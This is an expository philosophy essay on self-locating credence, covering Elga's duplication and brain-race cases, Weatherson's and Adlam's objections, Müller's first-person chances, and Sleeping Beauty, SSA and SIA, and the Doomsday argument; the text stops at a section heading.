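Elga replied to the charge by email, and Azhar and colleagues summarise his reply with his permission. He suggested that one could accept premise 3 without defending it if it has "independent appeal", meaning that it seems plausible even to someone not already committed to equal credence. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would avoid the circularity, but they don't find the premise appealing. They see nothing further to debate, since reasonable people can differ about an undefended premise.

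Calibration also supports Elga's view. Suppose the researchers run Coma a thousand times. Exactly one man wakes each time, and he wakes after heads about 100 times. If every man who woke were 50% confident of heads, they would be badly calibrated, because the coin would have landed heads for only about a tenth of them. We can work this out by counting runs, without deciding how much weight Al should get compared with his duplicate, because the two are never awake together.

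A nurse who knows the procedure and finds the man awake should be 10% confident of heads for the same reason. If the man is 50% confident, he and the nurse can share everything they know and still disagree about an ordinary coin. He can't appeal to his memories, because the nurse knows he would have them either way. This disagreement is a reason to favour 10% that doesn't assume the indifference principle, though it doesn't prove him wrong, since he may have started with different credences.

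The difficult step is getting from Coma back to Toss and Duplication. In a thousand runs of Toss and Duplication, both men wake every time. About 100 of the awakenings are Al's after heads, and about 900 are the duplicate's after tails. If we count these awakenings equally, heads again comes out at 10%. But if we give each of Al's awakenings nine times the weight of one of the duplicate's, we get 900 against 900, or 50%. Here we do have to decide how to weigh the two men, which was the original question.

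Someone who denies that the cases are alike could therefore accept 10% in Coma and still be 90% confident of being Al in Toss and Duplication. Adlam thinks the cases do differ, because they involve different kinds of self-location. Another critic, Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that the man's evidence supports any precise credence.

Delayed Coma makes it harder to separate the cases. A man who is 90% confident of being Al during the five minutes should be 50% confident of heads if he is still awake at the end. The same would be true if the delay were only one second, but with no delay his confidence in heads would have to drop to 10%. He could defend this by saying that even a very short delay allows two men to be awake in the same state, which never happens in Coma. That difference is real, but it is odd that one second should matter so much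 to what he believes about a coin.

Elga's argument therefore makes unequal credence less attractive, though it doesn't force anyone to accept equal credence. A man who thinks he is more likely to be Al than to be the duplicate must either accept this sudden drop or wake up in Coma with a confidence in heads that doesn't match how often the coin lands heads.

Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue for equal credence without a coin in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. They start from the principle that your credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the environment. They then strengthen this principle to cover cases like Dr. Evil's, and conclude that he should divide his credence equally. The stronger principle would rule out favouring the moon just because it is different from a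 laboratory. But someone who favours the moon already thinks such differences matter, so he is unlikely to accept the principle.

### The brain race

If the indifference principle is correct, Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. Elga imagines him installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as Dr. Evil and each facing torture if it ever surrenders. Suppose he installs 300. When the message arrives, Dr. Evil, Dup and the 300 brains all have the experience of reading it. Each of these 302 individuals should be about 99% confident that he is one of the brains, and so should refuse to surrender.

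The Force could respond by making brains of its own and threatening to torture any that *don't* surrender. If it made 3,000, there would be 3,302 readers, and 3,001 of them, including Dup, would face torture for refusing. Each reader would then be about 91% confident that he was one of the 3,001, so surrendering would be safer after all. But Dr. Evil could have made millions of brains, and so on.

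A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers making them. If he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he made them and is not one of them. Elga gives the same answer he gave about Dr. Evil's childhood. The memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but every brain has it too, so having the memory doesn't show that someone is Dr. Evil.

Elga still admits he is uncomfortable that "the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of brain race". Giving up exact equality would not be enough to prevent the race. Suppose a reader always gives credence ½ to being the original Dr. Evil and divides the rest equally among the copies. With 300 brains in the battlestation, he would be almost 50% confident of being one of them and less than 0.2% confident of being Dup, so he would still refuse to surrender, and the Force would still have a reason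 to build more brains. If he stayed certain that he was the original, he could ignore the brains, but he would be making the mistake that Elga attributes to anyone who tells O'Leary to trust his memory.

The race also depends on what the reader wants. If he cared only about destroying the Earth and didn't mind being tortured, he would refuse to surrender no matter how many brains either side built, because his choice could affect the Earth only if he was the man on the moon.

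## Whether anything fixes the odds of being one copy

A complete description of Al's experiment covers the coin, the two bodies and the two rooms, but not the probability that the man now waking in one of those rooms is Al. Elga supplies that probability with his indifference principle. Weatherson and Adlam both deny that rationality requires the principle. Weatherson thinks the man should have no definite odds, while Adlam thinks he may have any odds he likes.

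### Ignorance without odds

Weatherson's main objection uses a distinction he traces to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she knows enough about the wheel to give each of its 37 slots the same probability. Keynes contrasted this with the price of copper in twenty years, for which he thought nobody could calculate a probability. Weatherson calls the first kind of proposition risky and the second uncertain. In his view, people have to learn something before they can treat a proposition as risky, but Elga's principle lets them do it merely because they are ignorant.

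To represent uncertainty, Weatherson replaces the man's single credence with a set of probability functions. The functions all give a risky proposition the same probability, but they give an uncertain one a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The waking man might give both "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" a range of 0.4 to 0.6, treating the two possibilities alike without giving either a credence of ½. With three or more copies, the set has to meet a stricter condition. If one function gives three copies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the set must also contain functions that give them these probabilities in each of the other five orders.

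Imprecise credences block Elga's derivation at its third premise. That premise is that the man should be 10% confident of heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This conditional confidence depends on his credence that he is Al, so if that credence is a range, his confidence in heads is also a range instead of exactly 10%.

| Range for "I am Al" | Range for heads, given HA or TD |
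|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9% to 14.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.7% to 30.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 0% to 100% |

Elga needs every function in the set to give exactly 10%, which happens only if p is 0.5 in all of them. He supports the premise with the Coma case, where only one man wakes, Al if the coin lands heads or the duplicate if it lands tails. Weatherson thinks that the man who wakes there should become uncertain about the coin.

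He compares this man to Jane, whose neighbour Mack chooses which of six horses to back by rolling a fair die. Jane knows about the die but nothing about the horses, so at first her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and her credence about the die becomes as indefinite as her credence about the horse. The man in Coma likewise knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson grants that the man has no reason to move his confidence in heads up or down, but denies that this is a reason to leave it at 10%.

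The comparison has a weakness, because the man in Coma knows a frequency that Jane does not. If Mack backed horses in many such races, the share of his wins in which the die showed 2 would depend on how often horse 2 won, and Jane has no idea of that. The man in Coma knows that the coin lands heads on about a tenth of the mornings when somebody wakes. If he ignores this, he may miss a good bet. Suppose a ticket costs 88 cents and pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. A man whose range for heads is 6.9% to 14.3% has no definite reason to buy it, since at the top of his range it is worth less than 86 cents. Yet if whoever woke bought a ticket in each of a thousand runs, the buyers would pay $880 and collect about $900.

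Weatherson could accept 10% in Coma and keep his ranges for Toss and Duplication, but he would need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Whether the two men share their evidence

Weatherson also doubts that people in the same subjective state must have the same evidence. On Timothy Williamson's theory, a person's evidence depends on what she knows. A woman who knows that she has hands can count this as evidence, and it rules out her being a brain in a vat, even if there is a brain whose experiences feel exactly like hers. John Campbell holds a related view about experience. He thinks two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences because they are seeing different cups. On that view, Elga's principle may be true but hardly ever applies.

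Elga would reject both theories, and Weatherson admits that merely citing them would beg the question. But his argument only requires that the man in Coma be unsure whether some theory of this kind is right, because he would then also be unsure whether his memories should make him more confident that he is Al. Weatherson adds that the man has new thoughts when he wakes and can't be certain that they are equally likely in Al and the duplicate. This point is less persuasive, because the researchers could guarantee that either man would wake with the same thoughts.

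The idea of indistinguishable experiences raises a further difficulty. In another of Weatherson's examples, a student called Dakota and her 999 duplicates wake in a thousand coloured cells. The colours change so gradually, from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, that nobody can distinguish a cell from the next one along. If Dakota must be equally confident of being in any two neighbouring cells, she must be equally confident of being in any of the thousand. But she can see that her walls are green, so she knows she isn't in the red cell. To avoid this problem, Weatherson suggests calling two positions similar only if exactly the same positions are indistinguishable from each. Neighbouring cells then don't count as similar, so the absurd result no longer follows.

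### No process that places anyone

Adlam's argument concerns pure self-locating uncertainty, where all the candidates are in the same possible world. In superficial cases, some process has settled the answer. If someone wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, biological processes determined when she woke, so she can base her credences on what she knows about how long people sleep. A driver who wonders whether she is in the slow lane is in a similar position, because a series of causes put her in her lane.

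The case of the two copies with blue and green hair is different because no event put "me" into one of the two bodies. The researchers' procedure explains only why one woman has blue hair and the other has green. Nobody else can share the copies' uncertainty. A technician who knows that the woman on the left has blue hair can't wonder whether "she" has blue hair without first specifying which woman he means, and then he knows the answer.

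Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, describe a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. They say that the fraction of red marbles, 43%, is not yet a probability, but becomes one when somebody picks a marble by a method that is blind to colour. Their target is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality and nothing selects one branch as the real one. The argument also bears on copies, because nothing selects one of two copies.

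A credence may not always need a selection process. Someone who has never looked up the billionth decimal digit of π can reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 1/10, although nothing chose that digit at random. But she could make the same guess about thousands of other digits and count how often she was right. To count correct guesses among copies, we would first have to decide whether to count each copy's guess equally.

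Jones and Müller make a similar argument about classical physics. They imagine a machine that duplicates a woman called Freya, so that one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. Before the experiment, Freya may want to know how likely she is to see green, but Jones and Müller point out that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with everything outside observers could measure. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help the observers, because one Freya sees green and another sees blue every time. If a physicist repeatedly went through the machine himself to collect statistics, there would soon be many copies of him with different statistics. Freya can choose to adopt Elga's principle, but it would be an addition to her physics.

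The LessWrong post *No, you don't need self-locating evidence* takes the opposite view. If someone is in Paris in half of the iterations of an experiment and in California in the other half, the post gives each city a probability of ½, whether or not there is a clone in the other city. This works if we can follow one traveller from one iteration to the next. But if there is always a clone, every iteration puts someone in each city, and "I am in Paris half of the time" already assumes a way to decide which of them is "I". Adlam argues that we can't follow a copy through repeated trials without changing the case. We would have to identify her as, say, the woman who had green hair last time, and then the colour of that woman's hair now would be an ordinary question about the world.

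This is also why Adlam thinks Coma cannot support Elga's third premise. The two possibilities in Coma belong to different worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, so the man's uncertainty is superficial and he should be 10% confident of heads. In Toss and Duplication, his credence in heads given HA or TD is a ratio that depends on p, which Adlam thinks he may choose freely. If he later learns that HA or TD is true, he should move to 10% whatever the ratio was.

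But then his conditional credences no longer tell him what to believe when he learns that the condition holds. Suppose he is 90% confident that he is Al, so that his credence in heads given HA or TD is 50%. He would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar for heads, with a refund if HA and TD are both false. If he then learns that one of them is true, he will think the ticket is worth only 10 cents and gladly sell it for 15, losing 30 cents however the coin landed.

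### Whose winnings count

Some philosophers have used bets to argue for particular self-locating credences. In one of Nick Bostrom's thought experiments, for example, 90% of a group of prisoners win their bets if they all adopt the credences he recommends. Adlam asks why a prisoner should care how many of the others win.

An example in Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* shows why the answer matters. Researchers make seven duplicates of you, dye each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow, and destroy your original body. The duplicate with red hair will die soon after waking. To put numbers on the case, suppose each duplicate can buy a 10-cent ticket that pays a dollar if her hair is red. They all reason alike, so either all of them buy a ticket or none do.

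If the goal is to maximise the total winnings of all seven, each should buy a ticket. Together they pay 70 cents and collect a dollar, and buying would be worthwhile at any price up to a seventh of a dollar per ticket. They therefore act as if each had a credence of 1/7 that her hair is red. But they might decide that money is no use to the red-haired woman, who is about to die, and count only the other six. Those six pay 60 cents and collect nothing, so nobody should buy a ticket at any price. They then act as if each were certain that her hair is not red.

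In another of Adlam's examples, five copies spend a year in comas. Researchers assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to her number. Each copy then wakes and bets on her own number before she can tell how heavy she is. The results below assume that the copies' masses end up proportional to their numbers.

| Number that all five bet on | Winners | Winners' share of the total mass |
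|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 | 56% |

Copies who want as many copies as possible to win should bet on 1. Adlam borrows the philosopher David Albert's idea of someone who cares more about her successors the more massive they are. Copies who care in this way should bet on 10.

In general, let W(i) be what copy i wins and cᵢ the weight that her winnings receive. The goal is to maximise

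G = c₁W(1) + c₂W(2) + … + cₙW(n).

The copies achieve it by acting as if their credences were pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ). Adlam excludes negative weights because they would lead the copies to accept bets that all of them are sure to lose. Any other weights are allowed, and once the copies have chosen them, nothing about the experiment can make different credences more successful. In an ordinary bet, by contrast, a gambler who has decided to maximise her total winnings still has to find out how often the coin lands heads. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, pure self-locating credences work as a "caring measure", a record of how much someone cares about each copy.

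This is a good reply to Bostrom, but it doesn't show that the credences only record caring. A woman may think there is a one-in-seven chance that her hair is red and also think that a dying woman has no use for money. She will bet just like a woman who is certain that her hair isn't red. If the stakes were small pleasures enjoyed at once, the two women would bet differently. Adlam could say that the first woman gives the duplicates different weights when the stakes change, but then her "credence" about her hair would depend on the prize, as beliefs normally don't.

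One can also ask which credences are most accurate. Suppose Al and his duplicate both have credence p that they are Al, and each receives a penalty equal to the square of the distance between his credence and the truth. Al's penalty is (1 − p)² and the duplicate's is p². If Al's penalty has weight w and the duplicate's has weight 1 − w, the total is

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p²,

which is lowest when p = w. Equal weights recommend a credence of ½, and counting only Al recommends certainty. Adlam makes the same point without the formula, which is that we have to decide whose true beliefs matter before we can say which credences are best at reaching the truth.

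Equal weights are more appealing for beliefs than for money. A man may not care whether his duplicate gets rich, but the duplicate's false beliefs are just as false as his own would be. Adlam considers a reviewer's suggestion that people are less free to choose their goals for belief than their practical goals. Even so, equal weighting would have to be a principle of rationality that we can know without experience, and Adlam doubts that it is one.

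### Bertrand's paradox

Adlam's doubts come from an old problem for the general principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no evidence to favour any of them. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If we divide the outcomes of a die roll into "one" and "not one", the rule gives a probability of ½ to rolling a one. This dependence is known as Bertrand's paradox.

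Adlam's main example is the probability that a needle dropped on a floor of parallel boards will cross a crack. We could treat all angles between the needle and the cracks as equally likely, or do the same for all distances between its ends, measured at right angles to the cracks. For a needle as long as a board is wide, the first method gives a probability of 2/π, or about 64%, and the second gives 50%.

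We can choose between these methods by finding out how the needle falls. If the person drops it without aiming, no angle is special, and experiments will confirm the first answer. If she aims at the cracks, neither method may be right. According to Adlam, the principle of indifference is a useful rule of thumb because the divisions that seem natural to us often match the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome. No such process determines which copy you are, so nothing could show that one person per possibility is the right division. With the five copies, we could instead divide the possibilities by mass and give the most credence to being the heaviest copy.

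The philosopher David Builes replies that the indifference principle for copies already specifies the division, because it requires equal credence in similar centred worlds. Adlam answers that we could just as easily adopt a "Die Principle" that always gives each side of a die the same probability. That principle would be clear, but it would be wrong for any weighted die. Adlam also notes that many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation reject equal credence for each observer, since they want credences to match quantum probabilities.

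The needle is not a very close analogy, though. Angle and distance are both natural ways to describe where a needle lands, but the waking copy wants to know which woman she is, so her question already divides the possibilities by person rather than by kilogram. Bertrand's paradox is a more serious threat where it is unclear how many observers there are. Adlam and Barandes say, for instance, that there is no well-defined way to count the branches in the many-worlds interpretation.

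### What an even split has in its favour

Builes also argues that none of the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another can favour one of two similar centred worlds. "I am Al" is no simpler than "I am the duplicate" and explains nothing more. Adlam agrees but, unlike Builes, thinks that rationality therefore doesn't constrain the odds, because no reason could ever favour being one copy over the other, whereas a fair die has reasons that might have favoured one side but happen to be balanced.

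Even if this is right, an even split has an advantage. A man who wants to be 70% confident of one possibility must decide which one, and he has nothing to base the decision on. An even split is the only precise credence that avoids this arbitrary choice, although Weatherson's matching ranges avoid it too.

Builes also argues that uneven credences force people to disagree with their duplicates. A man who is 90% confident that he is Al knows that his duplicate, with the same evidence, is also 90% confident that *he* is Al. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if the evidence permits just one rational opinion, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever permits more than one. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines Roger White's defence of indifference principles and four of his arguments that evidence never does, and argues that none of them succeeds.

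A defender of indifference between copies can also point out that it requires little. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* describes ten possible worlds, each with ten people who all have different experiences. In every world nine of the ten are deluded, and the one who isn't varies from world to world. Elga's principle doesn't require any of these people to be 90% confident of being deluded, because nobody shares a world with someone whose experiences match. According to the same paper, Builes prefers something like a weaker principle that covers only people who exist at the same time. The weaker principle would apply to Al and his duplicate but not to O'Leary's two awakenings.

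Adlam's position has a serious drawback, because it requires only that credences obey the laws of probability. Al may therefore be 99% confident that he is the original, or 99% confident that he is the duplicate, and the number of copies doesn't constrain his credence. Adlam discusses a case in which 999 ordinary people and one computer simulation all have the same experiences. It seems obvious that each should be nearly certain of not being the simulation. If none of the thousand were a simulation, each could be completely certain of not being one, and having just one simulation among them shouldn't change much.

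Adlam replies that the certainty in the second case may instead be certainty that experiences like these are incompatible with being a simulation. That claim is false if even one simulation has them, so we can't use it to decide how confident the thousand should be when there is one. This explains how certainty could disappear suddenly, but it doesn't make it any more reasonable for one of the thousand to be 99% confident that she *is* the simulation.

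The problem is clearer when lives are at stake. Imagine that a thousand copies of a woman wake up, and that 999 of them have swallowed a slow poison. Each can take an antidote, which will save her if she has swallowed the poison but kill her if she hasn't. On Adlam's view, each copy may be 99% confident that she is the healthy one and refuse the antidote. If they all do, 999 of them die. Refusing might make sense for someone who cares mainly about the healthy copy. But a selfish copy wants to survive whichever one she is, and it is hard to believe that she may assign any probability she likes to the antidote killing her. On Weatherson's view, she can't be 99% confident that she is the healthy one, because her credences must treat the copies alike. But if her range of credences for each possibility is very wide, his view may not require her to take the antidote either.

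### First-person chances as basic facts

Markus Müller, who wrote with Jones about Freya, agrees that physics doesn't tell a person what to expect when a machine duplicates her, but he thinks there is an answer. He and Kelvin McQueen debate his theory in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), which they call an adversarial collaboration, a paper that opponents write together. McQueen believes in a physical world that exists independently of observers. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, which begins with first-person states and treats the physical world as emerging from them. He considers "What will happen to me next?" a basic question and thinks the chances that answer it don't depend on any facts about bodies.

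In the simplest version of the theory, a string of 0s and 1s, x, describes everything about you at a given moment. The next moment adds another digit, b, with the probability

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where xb is the longer string and P favours strings that short computer programs can produce. You should therefore expect experiences that continue the regularities in your life so far. Müller regards these probabilities as objective chances, even though other people can't directly observe which experience you have next.

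On this theory, the man who wakes in Al's experiment is a pattern that both bodies represent, not Al or the duplicate. Müller compares asking which body he is to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right. The man can still ask what he will experience next, for instance whether someone will tell him he is the original.

Müller's theory assigns chances without counting copies. He applies it to Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of scattered matter, complete with false memories. Some cosmological models imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains in the same state. Müller argues that you should expect ordinary experiences next no matter how many there are, because a sudden change from an orderly life to chaos takes a longer program to describe. So one can believe in first-person chances and still reject Elga's principle. However, the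 simple version of the theory doesn't quite provide definite numbers, because they depend partly on which of many possible universal computers runs the programs.

McQueen objects that it is unclear what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one state to the next, after a duplication it must go into one of the bodies and leave the other without a self. If a self is just a series of connected states, what connects them is usually continuity in space and time, but Müller's states aren't located in space or time. Müller answers that his theory needs no selves and treats both copies as equally conscious. He adds that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

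He concedes that this comparison is incomplete. Physicists can test quantum probabilities together by repeating an experiment many times, but observers generally can't test private chances together. Müller describes a woman, Alice, who goes through n rounds of duplication, with the two copies seeing different things each time. Some of the resulting 2ⁿ women will have records that seem to refute his theory. He says that Alice is very unlikely to become one of them, but that claim relies on the chances the theory itself assigns. The women couldn't settle the matter by comparing records, because they would find every possible record exactly once, whatever the chances had been.

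## Comparing worlds that contain different numbers of copies

In Al's experiments, the researchers made exactly one duplicate however the coin landed. The problem is harder when the coin determines how many people there are. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of a 2002 book, Nick Bostrom imagines an otherwise empty world in which a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin and then creates people. In the version used here, it creates one person, in room 1, if the coin lands heads, and two people, in rooms 1 and 2, if it lands tails. (Bostrom's version swaps heads and tails and uses beards instead of room numbers.) The rooms are dark, and everyone in them has the same experiences and knows how the machine works. A woman wakes in one of the rooms. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads, first in the dark and then after the lights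 come on and she sees that she is in room 1?

Elga's indifference principle gives only part of the answer. The woman could be in room 1 after heads (H1), in room 1 after tails (T1) or in room 2 after tails (T2). She should give T1 and T2 equal credence, but the principle doesn't cover H1, which belongs to a different world. If h is her credence in heads, the principle requires only that

P(H1) = h and P(T1) = P(T2) = (1 − h)/2,

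which leaves h open. When she learns that she is in room 1, she can rule out T2, and her credence in heads becomes

P(heads | room 1) = h / [h + (1 − h)/2] = 2h / (1 + h).

Although the coin is fair, she cannot consistently be 50% confident of heads both before and after the lights come on. By the formula, if she starts at ½ she must move to 2/3, and she can end at ½ only if she started at 1/3. As Bostrom explains, finding herself in room 1 must be at least some evidence for heads, because if she had found herself in room 2, she would have known that the coin landed tails.

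### Two rules for weighing worlds

Bostrom names two rules that would settle the value of h. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the woman keeps each world's ordinary probability and then reasons as if someone had picked her at random from the observers of her kind in that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all possible observers, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. (Bostrom treats SIA as an extra premise that one can add to SSA, which comes to the same thing here.) If world w has ordinary probability P(w) and contains N(w) observers, her credence in being any particular one of them is

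- P(w) / N(w) under SSA, and
- P(w) / E[N] under SIA, where E[N] is the expected number of observers.

In the incubator, SSA gives ½ to H1 and ¼ each to T1 and T2. The observer's credence in heads is ½ when she wakes and 2/3 when she sees that she is in room 1. SIA divides the ½ probability of each coin result by the expected number of observers, 1.5, so H1, T1 and T2 each get 1/3. Her credence in heads is then 1/3 when she wakes and ½ when she sees that she is in room 1.

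The rules differ only when the number of observers is uncertain. Bostrom also describes a dungeon with 100 prisoners, 90 in blue cells and 10 in red ones. A prisoner who can't see the colour of his cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, whichever rule he follows.

Repeating the experiment does not show which rule is right. In a thousand runs, the incubator would produce heads about 500 times and create about 1,500 people, about 500 of them after heads. Heads therefore accounts for half the runs but a third of the people. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, makes the same point about a similar case and says the difficulty is connecting these frequencies with what an observer should believe. Bets don't settle the question either until we know how each person regards the other's winnings.

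### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in a version that Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? The days correspond to the rooms, so she has the same three possibilities as the woman in the incubator.

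Elga argues that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. By the indifference principle, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely if the coin landed tails. Suppose she then learns that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever the result, so they could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. Elga concludes that she should then be 50% confident of heads, which means that before learning the day, she should give equal credence to heads on Monday and tails on Monday. All three possibilities therefore get 1/3.

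David Lewis replied that Beauty should stay at 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and so learns nothing relevant by waking. This implies that she should be 2/3 confident of heads once she learns that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted this implication, but according to Barlow, nearly all later authors have found it unsatisfactory. People who answer 1/2 are called "halfers", and those who answer 1/3 are called "thirders". The debate continues, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position.

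"Double halfers" want Beauty's credence in heads to be ½ both before and after she learns that it is Monday, so they have to change the rules for revising credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of proposals, on which people first revise their credences in claims without indexicals and then work out their self-locating credences from those. Barlow objects that such changes produce operations with undesirable mathematical properties.

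### Four principles that conflict

Barlow asks which plausible principles an observer's credences could satisfy in any case like this. There are four, and applied to the incubator they come to the following:

1. Null sets: she gives no credence to outcomes that have no chance of happening, or to being in an empty room.
2. Indifference: given which rooms have people in them, she is equally likely to be in each.
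3. Equivalent information: if she learns which room she is in, she should have the same credence in heads as an outsider who knows that someone is in that room.
4. The Principal Principle: before she learns anything more, her credence in heads should equal the coin's chance of landing heads.

Barlow motivates the third principle by imagining that the outsider phones room 1 and the woman answers. She now knows which room she is in, and the outsider knows that someone is there. They can tell each other everything they know, so it would be strange for them to disagree about the coin. In the incubator case, someone is in room 1 however the coin lands, so the outsider still assigns each outcome a probability of ½.

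Let a be the woman's credence in H1 and b her credence in T1. The first principle makes her credence in T2 equal to 1 − a − b. Indifference then requires a + 2b = 1, equivalent information requires a = b, and the Principal Principle requires a = ½. No values of a and b meet all three conditions, so she has to give one of them up.

| Principle given up | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads on waking | Heads in room 1 |
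|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal Principle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Equivalent information | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Indifference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first row is SIA and the second is SSA. In the last row, the woman is certain she is in room 1 before she has seen anything, which is hard to accept.

Barlow proves that the conflict is general. No credences satisfy all four principles unless the number of observers is fixed, at least on the assumption that there are any. If we give up the Principal Principle, then under a mild condition only one set of credences satisfies the rest. For any claim F about the world, with X the number of observers, it is

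P(F) = E[1_F X] / E[X],

where 1_F is 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false. This is the weighting by numbers that SIA recommends, but Barlow derives it without supposing that anyone picks an observer at random.

An example from John Pittard shows an odd consequence of giving up equivalent information. Four people, A, B, C and D, go to sleep, and the experimenters choose one of them at random as the Waker. They wake the Waker three times during the night, once with each of the others, and erase everyone's memories after each waking. Suppose that A and B wake together. One of them must be the Waker, and their situations are exactly alike, so a probability of ½ each seems right. Barlow's thirder formula gives the same answer. For a halfer, the chance that A is the Waker is ¼, and only a third of the Waker's awakenings are with B, so the chance of both is 1/12. The chance that B is the Waker is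 also ¼, and in that case A wakes only with B. A should therefore be three times as confident that B is the Waker as that she herself is. By the same reasoning, B should be three times as confident that the Waker is A. They disagree even though they can share everything they know. Pittard remains a halfer and accepts the disagreement.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (Walleghem, 2026) describes a copying version of Sleeping Beauty that raises a similar problem for halfers. Beauty is in one of two identical sealed labs. If a coin lands tails, researchers put a copy of her in the other lab. An outsider called Prince Probability, who doesn't know which lab she started in, opens one. He is certain to find a Beauty after tails and has a 50% chance after heads. His overall chance of finding one is therefore ¾, and if he does, his credence in heads falls from ½ to (½ × ½) / ¾ = 1/3.

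Walleghem argues that Beauty's credence in heads should have been 1/3 all along, because her lab was certain to contain a Beauty after tails but had only a 50% chance of containing one after heads. A halfer can object that this treats her lab as one she might have found empty, which was possible for the Prince but not for her. The objection blocks the direct argument, but Beauty and the Prince can still disagree after sharing all their evidence about the coin. He had a 50% chance of visiting her lab however the coin landed, so his visit gives a halfer no reason to move from ½.

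### Reference classes and the Doomsday argument

SSA must also specify which observers count as "of one's kind", a group philosophers call the reference class. Suppose the incubator's world also contains M outsiders, who know they are not in the rooms, and the coin doesn't affect their number. If the reference class includes them, waking in a dark room is evidence for tails, because a larger share of the class is in dark rooms after tails. The credence in heads is then (M + 2)/(3M + 4) on waking and (M + 2)/(2M + 3) on learning that one is in room 1.

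| Outsiders in the reference class | Heads on waking | Heads in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 50% |

With a large enough reference class, SSA gives almost the same answers as SIA. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) shows in general that the outsiders make no difference under SIA. SSA divides by the size of the class and SIA multiplies by it, so the size cancels, leaving only the number of people who have the same evidence as oneself, which is one after heads and two after tails.

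Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie to argue for a fairly broad reference class. A plan calls for rearing three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. You know the plan and that you are female, but not which batch was to be female. It seems reasonable to conclude that it was the large one, and if everyone in the experiment reasoned this way, five thousand would be right and three wrong. For SSA to give this answer, your reference class must include both sexes. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, which reasonable people can do differently. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express a belief about the world and so shouldn't affect our beliefs about it.

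The choice matters in the Doomsday argument, which Leslie credits to the physicist Brandon Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human being. Suppose ordinary evidence about asteroids and other dangers leads you to think that totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans are equally likely. If you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all humans, your chance of having your birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. Your birth rank therefore favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, and you should be 99.9% confident that humanity will end relatively soon. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identifies SSA as the premise behind this reasoning. The woman who moves from 1/2 to 2/3 on seeing that she is in room 1 makes the same inference with smaller numbers.

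SIA cancels the effect. Before you consider your birth rank, SIA gives the larger population a thousand times more weight because it contains a thousand times more people. Learning your birth rank removes this advantage and returns you to even odds. Similarly, the woman in the incubator starts at 1/3 and returns to 1/2.

A halfer can also draw surprising conclusions about distant places. In one of Barlow's examples, the universe has two zones of equal size. Observers arise at a known rate in the first, but the rate in the second may be either low or high. Suppose, for illustration, that one site in a thousand has an observer in the first zone, and that the rate in the second is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in ten. Under SSA, an observer who learns that she is in the first zone should become 98% confident that the second is sparsely populated, even though she has seen nothing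 of it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

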